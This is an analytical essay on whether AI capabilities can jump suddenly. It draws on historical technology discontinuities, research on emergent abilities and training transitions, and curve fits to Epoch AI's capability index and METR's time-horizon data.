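Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship and took more than a week. The first telegraph cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in 16 hours. It was much faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for anything over about 1,400 words. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the weak signals and blew out the insulation. The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one began working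 only in 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a broader measure, the amount of data a link can carry multiplied by the distance, and finds no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts warns of uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they probably don't affect that conclusion.

Intercontinental missiles caused a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings because they had to be very fast to cross at all. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its initial speed. Crossing the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, while the fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' record averaged 288 knots. Rockets could therefore improve steadily for years without affecting the record, then beat it by a wide margin once they had the range. Aircraft also had to gain enough range before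 the 1919 flight. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. By the time aircraft had the range, they were much faster.

Superconductors were different because the rate of progress changed too. They carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature rose by about 0.41 degrees a year between 1911 and 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year after the jump of 1987, about 14 times as fast.

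AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was too little to count as a jump. That trend was based on only two years of contest results. AlexNet still persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks, and that switch led to today's AI systems. A forecaster who looked only for large gains in scores would have missed its importance.

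### What the jumps had in common

Grace found jumps most often in product features, such as a ship's size, rather than in measures of overall performance. Counting jumps of every size, the 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 each and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three trends in value for money had none, although they were also the hardest to measure. Four of the ten large robust events were faster ways to cross the Atlantic, where a new technology counted only once it could travel the whole distance.

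Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Some of the connection may be an artefact of sparse data. If growth speeds up soon after one record and the next record comes years later, that next record will be far above the old trend even without a sudden jump. The pyramids could be an example. After a gap of more than a thousand years in the data, the height of the tallest structure rose from 13 metres to 62.5 metres with Djoser's pyramid, then reached 146.5 metres about a century later. Still, a forecaster who sees AI jump above its trend has some reason to doubt that the old rate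 of progress will resume.

### How far the counts give a base rate

Of the trends, 32% had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts presents this as an upper bound at best, because it searched for technologies that had jumped. Some events also count more than once, with the pyramid appearing in three overlapping trends for the height of structures, and the Great Eastern and the 1919 flight in two trends each. But merging related trends raises the share to 43% (9 of 21 areas), so the bias comes mainly from the choice of areas.

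Nuño Sempere, who had studied ship sizes independently, tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read about each, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample). He assumed that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which gave 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 debate between Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, he pointed out that his rate of big jumps was much higher than the 5% the participants kept mentioning.

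Sempere's sample is less biased, but his judgements are rougher and he suspected that he was seeing too many jumps. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two studies measured different stages of a selection process. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates, while the 32% was the share of strong candidates that were confirmed. Of the eight technologies in both studies, AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. This suggests that Sempere's assumption of one third was reasonable, though eight cases is a very small sample.

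Sempere estimated a yearly rate from how long technologies that jumped took to do so, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance of a jump each year for a technology that jumps at all. He raised his estimates for AI by intuition, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. Commenters disputed that, since GPT-3 had followed an existing trend.

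These figures imply very different chances of a large robust jump within ten years, if the yearly or per-record chance stays constant.

| Assumption | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, AI Impacts' average across its trends | 1% |
| 0.2% a year, its average for trends that had such a jump | 2% |
| 10% of technologies ever jump, and those do so at 1% a year (Sempere) | 1% |
| 30% chance that AI ever jumps, and 2% a year if so (Sempere, adjusted) | 5% |
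| 1.4% per new data point (AI Impacts), with six a year | 57% |

The last row illustrates how much depends on whether a forecaster counts years or records, and is not a forecast. Records in AI Impacts' older trends were often decades apart, but AI developers set new ones every few months.

The other rows, which give chances between 1% and 5%, are also a poor guide to AI, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress and AI has been progressing so fast. The 1919 flight was four times as fast as the best ship. A fourfold gain in the time horizon, at the old doubling time of 207 days, would put a model only 14 months ahead of trend. To count as even a moderate jump, a single model would need a horizon about 200,000 times longer than the previous model's. If the previous horizon were two hours, the new one would be roughly two centuries of full-time work.

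One of Sempere's commenters similarly calculated that a secret $1 trillion project, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. So forecasters can learn almost nothing from the historical rate about jumps of six months or a year, which are the ones they most need to detect.

A better measure would compare each surprise with the usual forecast errors for that technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed one from data on 53 technologies. They modelled costs as falling by a constant percentage each year, plus random shocks that partly carry over into the next year, and derived how large forecast errors should be at different time horizons. Under such a model, a jump is an error far larger than the technology's past would suggest, however many years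 of progress it represents.

### Warning and recognition

Forecasters could have predicted some of the jumps by watching the right trend. Grace notes that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so a forecaster could have predicted that the speed of military delivery across the Atlantic would jump once rockets had the range. This required tracking rockets before they could cross the Atlantic, because they did not appear in the record of transatlantic speeds until they broke it.

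The warning before the jump in superconducting temperatures came more from theory than from the trend. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The result was only modestly ahead of an uneven trend, but nobody had expected that kind of material to work so well. The next year, a related ceramic superconducted at more than 90 kelvin.

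In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) argues that important advances usually follow a period of fast or accelerating progress. Intense flash lamps preceded the laser, and a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet" preceded penicillin. But he also finds that experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of the size of the first atomic explosion, and some expected the bomb to fail entirely.

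First versions are also easy to dismiss because most work badly. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication. In Korzekwa's account, scepticism and misunderstanding largely caused a ten-year delay in developing penicillin, and even its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. The public instead overestimated the first transatlantic telegraph cable, celebrating it in the streets in 1858. When the cable failed, people lost confidence in the idea, and its main promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money to try again until 1864.

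Korzekwa drew these patterns largely from AI Impacts' candidates, so they have the same selection bias. He puts the chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. If they hold for AI, an important new ability will probably appear first in a system that performs badly, and then improve quickly. A forecaster would then learn more from the speed of the next few improvements than from the quality of the first version.

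Another of Sempere's commenters shared Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth curves found in hindsight. The commenter suggested asking whether an advance was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, and wondered whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth curves. He had counted wartime radar as a jump even though engineers improved it in steps, because the steps came fast enough to make German submarines much less effective.

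The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule about poor first versions. Materials were so scarce, and a usable weapon was needed so urgently, that the scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. If an AI developer had similar reasons to perfect a system in secret, outsiders might never see the poor first version that usually gives warning.

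## Sudden changes in training and scaling experiments

Researchers can train AI models under controlled conditions and record when each ability appears, which gives more direct evidence than precedents from other technologies. Some researchers compare finished models of different sizes, while others follow a single model through its checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Both groups usually track the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but individual abilities often improve less smoothly.

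### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gathered dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times that number did far better.

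A flat score can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type trained with about eight times as much computing power.

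Wei and colleagues warned that scoring methods might explain part of the pattern. On six of the tasks, smaller models were already assigning higher probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But these probabilities did not indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a general explanation. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent,

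probability of success = p^L

When per-step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, success on a 30-step task rises from about 4% to 74%.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |

Small tests make the leap look even sharper. At 80% per step, a model completes the 30-step task about once in 800 attempts, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 such tasks and seem to lack the ability altogether. The formula is approximate because real mistakes are not independent and a model can sometimes correct its own errors.

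Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule could explain sudden jumps in capability. They had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores jumped from one model size to the next. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that every model scored above chance even under the strict rule.

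They then looked at the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, which give credit only for an exact match or only when the model's top choice is correct. For LaMDA, the leaps they examined disappeared under the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each answer.

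The criticism shows that a forecaster could have predicted many leaps by tracking a quantity that changes more smoothly. The leaps still matter, because a company that needs all 30 steps done correctly faces a practical threshold.

A smoother metric does not always remove the sudden jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Scores on both tests still stayed flat and then rose.

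Smooth metrics can also improve when a model is no better at identifying correct answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with models whose answers don't depend on the question. On four-option questions, a model that always assigns all its probability to one option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always assigns equal probability to all four gets 0.75.

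Some tasks require a minimum model size, whichever metric is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers.

### Transitions during training

The best-studied sudden change inside a training run involves induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Alice Moreau" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Moreau" the next time "Alice" appears.

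For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual attention heads in more than 50,000 trials. They measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved sharply during the short window in which induction heads formed. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

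Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the improvement by altering the architecture so that these heads could form in a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

Another example is grokking, in which a network masters its training examples early but begins to handle new ones only much later. In the standard experiment, described by Barez and colleagues, a small network learns modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Its accuracy on the training examples soon approaches 100%, while its accuracy on unseen ones stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. Researchers examined the finished network's internal workings and found that it had learned a general method based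 on trigonometry. Earlier checkpoints showed this method developing gradually during the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen examples jumped once the general method took over and the network discarded what it had memorised.

Both examples are real transitions, but neither implies that capability will jump between released models. A model that trains on 300 billion tokens passes the induction-head window in the first 2% of training, so every released version already has the ability. Users would see a jump only if the new model had passed a transition that the old one had not reached. Grokking experiments also use small datasets that the network sees many times, and Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large language models.

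### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If abilities can appear suddenly, why is the loss curve so smooth? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful first. If the k-th skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after n skills

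remaining avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

This is a smooth power law, although every skill arrived in a single step.

They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks and α set to 0.4. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular digits, each 0 or 1, had an odd or even sum. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. The most common subtask makes up about a third of all examples and the 100th most common only about one in 1,800, so a network could go from complete failure to mastery on the 100th without visibly changing the total loss.

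Real language models fit the theory less closely. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the openly published Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, loss fell suddenly at a particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens requires many skills at once. This explanation would be consistent with the theory but does not confirm it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but in its rival account the network acquires them at a steady pace.

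Even so, the artificial task shows that a smooth total can hide large jumps, much as a steady capability index can hide a jump on one benchmark.

### Luck between training runs

Most scaling studies train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* why this can produce misleading jumps in performance. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they used 200 random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

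At many model sizes, runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Highly successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. They were perfect on sums of the length they had trained on, so a test limited to that length would not have revealed this failure.

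Zhao and colleagues then tried a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they did 80 runs in which they randomised its last attention layer and output layer and continued training on a mixture of web text and MMLU questions.

| MMLU share of training data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format |
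| 10% | One group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing |
| More than 20% | All scored around or above 25% |

At the 10% share, the runs still fell into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule had not caused the split. Training loss showed no such split. The ability was modest, since the successful runs had mainly learned to answer in the right format.

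Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four sizes, and the chances of success from smallest to largest are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The first success has a 10% chance of coming at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 38% at the third and 23% at the fourth. The same gradual improvement could therefore look to a forecaster like an early breakthrough or a late one, and one failed run is weak evidence that a model is too small.

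### Seeing an ability before it shows in the score

The easiest early signal to obtain is a more finely graded score. In the GPT-3 arithmetic experiments, it revealed progress in a model 500 times smaller than the largest. But Schaeffer and colleagues found this after the leap was known, and partial progress does not show when an ability will become useful.

A second method is to track a progress measure, a number calculated from a model's internal workings that rises as the mechanism behind an ability forms. For induction heads, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a head's attention to the correct earlier label minus its attention to the incorrect one. In grokking, a progress measure rises throughout the period of flat test performance before the jump. Barez and colleagues report that the attention patterns relevant to grammar and to recalling facts also formed before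 test performance improved.

Researchers usually work out a progress measure from the finished model and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, so they use it more often to explain past jumps than to predict new ones. The local learning coefficient estimates how complex a model is from how its loss responds to small changes in its parameters. It shifts at about the same time as known stages of training, but according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

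For one very simple task, theory does predict how long an induction head takes to appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that this time grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time.

#### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict an ability that current models lack. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. They noticed that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a lower level of general capability than models given only a few examples in their prompt. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the earlier the ability appeared.

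They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a curve for the loss E at which the ability first appears:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Fitting the curve gives k, α and C. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

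All four forecasts were accurate. The researchers then withheld the later checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked. The last column below converts their results into time, assuming the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold each year.

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Equivalent lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times | 13 months |
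| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's warning would be valuable, but these are best cases. For GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also contrast their results with those of OpenAI, which predicted some scores across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, or about five years on the same assumption. OpenAI's task was much easier because small models already showed, to some degree, the abilities it was predicting.

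They also used the method to forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would become able to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The models they had, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion, but they had no LLaMA 2 model large enough to check.

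### Predicting scores across tasks and model families

Other methods predict scores from computing power, loss or earlier results, and most can extrapolate only once some sign of the ability has appeared. The evidence on how well they work is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied too much or followed no trend.

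Small differences in method also affected whether a trend appeared. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Forecasters may therefore see a flat line because the models they compare are too similar.

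*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) later reported better results. It trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. That average could still include large misses. If a method were off by 30 points on two tasks and by 1 point on the other 64, its average error would be 1.9 points.

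*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the calculation and reports accurate predictions for versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its formula held across a 1,000-fold range of training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) addresses an easier problem, predicting how models will rank on a task. A correct ranking can help a developer choose between models, but it does not show when any of them will become good enough to use.

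Researchers can also pool public results from many developers, an approach called observational scaling laws. Ruan and colleagues (2024) did this by estimating underlying capability from benchmark scores, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The approach suits outsiders because they don't have to train models themselves. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that developers may train models on material resembling the test. This can make scores look more predictable, and it mixes the effect of scale with changes in training practice over time. Curves fitted to the public record of released models have the same weakness.

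### What outside forecasters can use

Nearly all of these methods start from a known ability. Snell and colleagues needed a benchmark and hundreds of worked examples, and researchers must already understand a mechanism before they can build a progress measure for it. Neither approach gives warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test. POLCA, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, is a partial exception. It groups training examples whose loss falls in a similar pattern, which can reveal a concept that the model learned abruptly even if nobody has named it first, but it needs the training record.

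Outsiders rarely have that record for the most advanced models. They can study checkpoints from open families such as Pythia and OpenLLaMA, but these models may differ from leading ones in important ways. Snell and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not transfer to models trained by other methods. They compare models by their loss in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. If a developer adds an ability later, for instance through reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, pretraining loss may not reflect it.

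A forecaster with access only to finished models can still record partial progress, use enough questions to distinguish a 0.1% success rate from zero, and estimate accuracy on individual steps as well as whole tasks. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the forecaster can also fine-tune it on a worrying task and see whether the ability appears early. Developers could do all of this sooner, on checkpoints saved during training.

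## Curves fitted to the record of AI capabilities

Outside forecasters mostly have only the scores of released models, so they fit curves to those scores and extrapolate. Most of the fits show AI progress speeding up in 2024, but they differ on the date, the size of the change and whether it will last.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two measures it built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. It took the logarithm of the time horizon, so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other values are fitted.

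| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and rate |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet at a corner | At most one slope break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The yearly gain grows by a fixed amount |
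| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score approaches infinity at t₀ |

Flexible curves tend to follow past data closely whether or not they predict well, so Epoch AI tested them on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later ones. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors each time. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors on models released within the following six months.

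Fitting reasoning models (trained to work through long chains of steps before answering) separately from other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. In those fits, reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML.

Several accelerating curves scored almost as well as the top-ranked curve. The ranking sometimes changed when Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test can hardly distinguish such curves. For example, if one curve rises by a steady 14 points a year, and another starts at that rate but speeds up by 3 points a year every year, they differ by 0.4 points after six months and 13.5 points after three years.

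The test was also easier than real forecasting. No reasoning models had come out by June 2024, so nobody could have fitted a second line to them. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew what had happened. The study is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weaker evidence that a forecaster using these methods would have predicted the acceleration.

The exception, WeirdML, has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

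### How firm the two rates are

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis for the ECI alone, with data up to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models, a slope ratio of about 2.2.

The estimate of 14 points a year looks firm. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This steadiness is also evidence against accelerating growth, which would have made the second rate higher.

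The non-reasoning slope of 6.4 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Refitting the line to Epoch AI's published scores without GPT-4 raises the slope to 10.8 points a year and lowers the slope ratio to 1.3. There is no good reason to discard GPT-4, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score runs from 121 to 130. If the true score were 122, the non-reasoning slope would be 8.2 points a year and the slope ratio 1.7. Part of the measured acceleration therefore reflects GPT-4's unusually high score for its release date.

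The date of the acceleration is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, so they cannot have caused an acceleration that began in April.

Something else may have caused the break. Non-reasoning models gained about 11 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But the early date could also come from the method. Two lines that have to meet at a corner cannot reproduce a jump in level, so fitting them to a record that contains one may put the corner before the jump. Epoch AI's two separate lines, if extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. The estimated month of a break is therefore weak evidence about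 its cause.

### What a forecaster could have known in September 2024

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon existed in September 2024, but suppose a forecaster at that time had today's scores for the five record-setting models already released. A line fitted to all five rises 2.3 points a year. Without GPT-4, the line rises 11.5 points a year, because the other four models all came out between February and June 2024.

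For 12 September, the flatter line predicts a best score of 129.2 and the steeper line predicts 132.6. OpenAI released o1-mini that day, and it scored 136.6, with a 90% interval of 133 to 138. A forecaster using the flatter line should have been very surprised. One using the steeper line could reasonably have suspected luck, since the bottom of the interval was just above the predicted score.

The full version of o1 was released in December and scored 142.7, about 7 points above even the steeper line. Its interval, 141 to 144, was well above the prediction. So a forecaster using an index like this could have been fairly confident after about three months that something had changed.

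Working out what had changed would have taken longer. The next table uses Epoch AI's later estimates of the two rates (6.4 and 14.2 points a year) and of the gap between the two lines on the day o1-mini came out (4.7 points).

| Reading of September 2024 | Forecast for March 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 136 | 139 | 144 |
| Level jump only | 140 | 144 | 148 |
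| Slope break only | 140 | 147 | 157 |
| Level jump and slope break | 144 | 151 | 162 |
| Actual best score | 143 | 150 | 162 |

In March 2025, a jump alone and a slope break alone still implied the same score, and the actual record was between that score and the forecast for both together. In April, seven months after o1-mini, OpenAI's o3 largely ruled out a jump alone by scoring 6 points more than a jump would have predicted.

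By June 2026, a forecaster who had accepted the jump but kept the old rate would have been 14 points too low, which is a year of progress at the new rate. Treating 2024 as one stage of a continuing acceleration would have made the forecast too high, since the rate stayed near 14 points a year for almost two years after September 2024.

### METR's doubling times

METR's record begins in 2019, so forecasters have more starting points to choose from. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in February 2028 at the slowest of these rates and in January 2027 at the fastest.

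Either a slope break in 2024 or gradual acceleration would produce this pattern. The three estimates also share their most recent models, so an error in the data on those models would affect all three estimates, especially the one from the shortest series.

METR found such an error and corrected it in March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At 89 days per doubling, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress. If the correction lowered the horizon of the newest model in a two-year series by 20% and left the first model's unchanged, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 89 to about 93 days. The correction was far too small to explain the acceleration, but it could still mislead someone who compared an uncorrected figure with a corrected one.

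A ceiling in the test can cause larger errors. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, going from 16 hours to 64 in eight months, but the available tasks cannot measure anything above 16 hours. The chart shows a plateau even though growth is steady. If the evaluator then adds longer tasks, the next reading is 64 hours, and the same steady growth looks like a fourfold jump. METR's chart was at risk of both errors until Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, the November results showed some abilities still growing exponentially.

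Changes in scoring can have similar effects on the ECI. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reported that the index had begun to use each model's strongest result across all settings, such as different reasoning modes. That could favour newer models if evaluators test them in more settings. Scores for the same model also change between editions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Jaeho Lee's data insight, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its score was 169 by November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Astra's older score would show a gain of 8 points instead of 5.

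### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They estimated from their simplest curve that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025.

This S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the same data they had used for fitting. They had also fitted their curve to minimise squared error in minutes, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting 20 seconds for a model with a 2-second horizon is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.09 to the squared error, while predicting 176 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon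 is wrong by 10% and adds 256. The S-curve therefore fits the latest few models closely but is barely affected by the early ones, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

New models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple curve. A symmetrical S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when it stops accelerating. The simple curve reached that point in mid-2025, when the horizon was about two hours, so its ceiling was roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, exceeded that ceiling, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February was three times the ceiling. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

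Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as the older sources of improvement were running out.

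The projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, so only results from later models can test it. In June 2026, reasoning is at half its maximum and base ability is above half. Under the formula, neither can double from there, so the horizon can never reach four times its June level.

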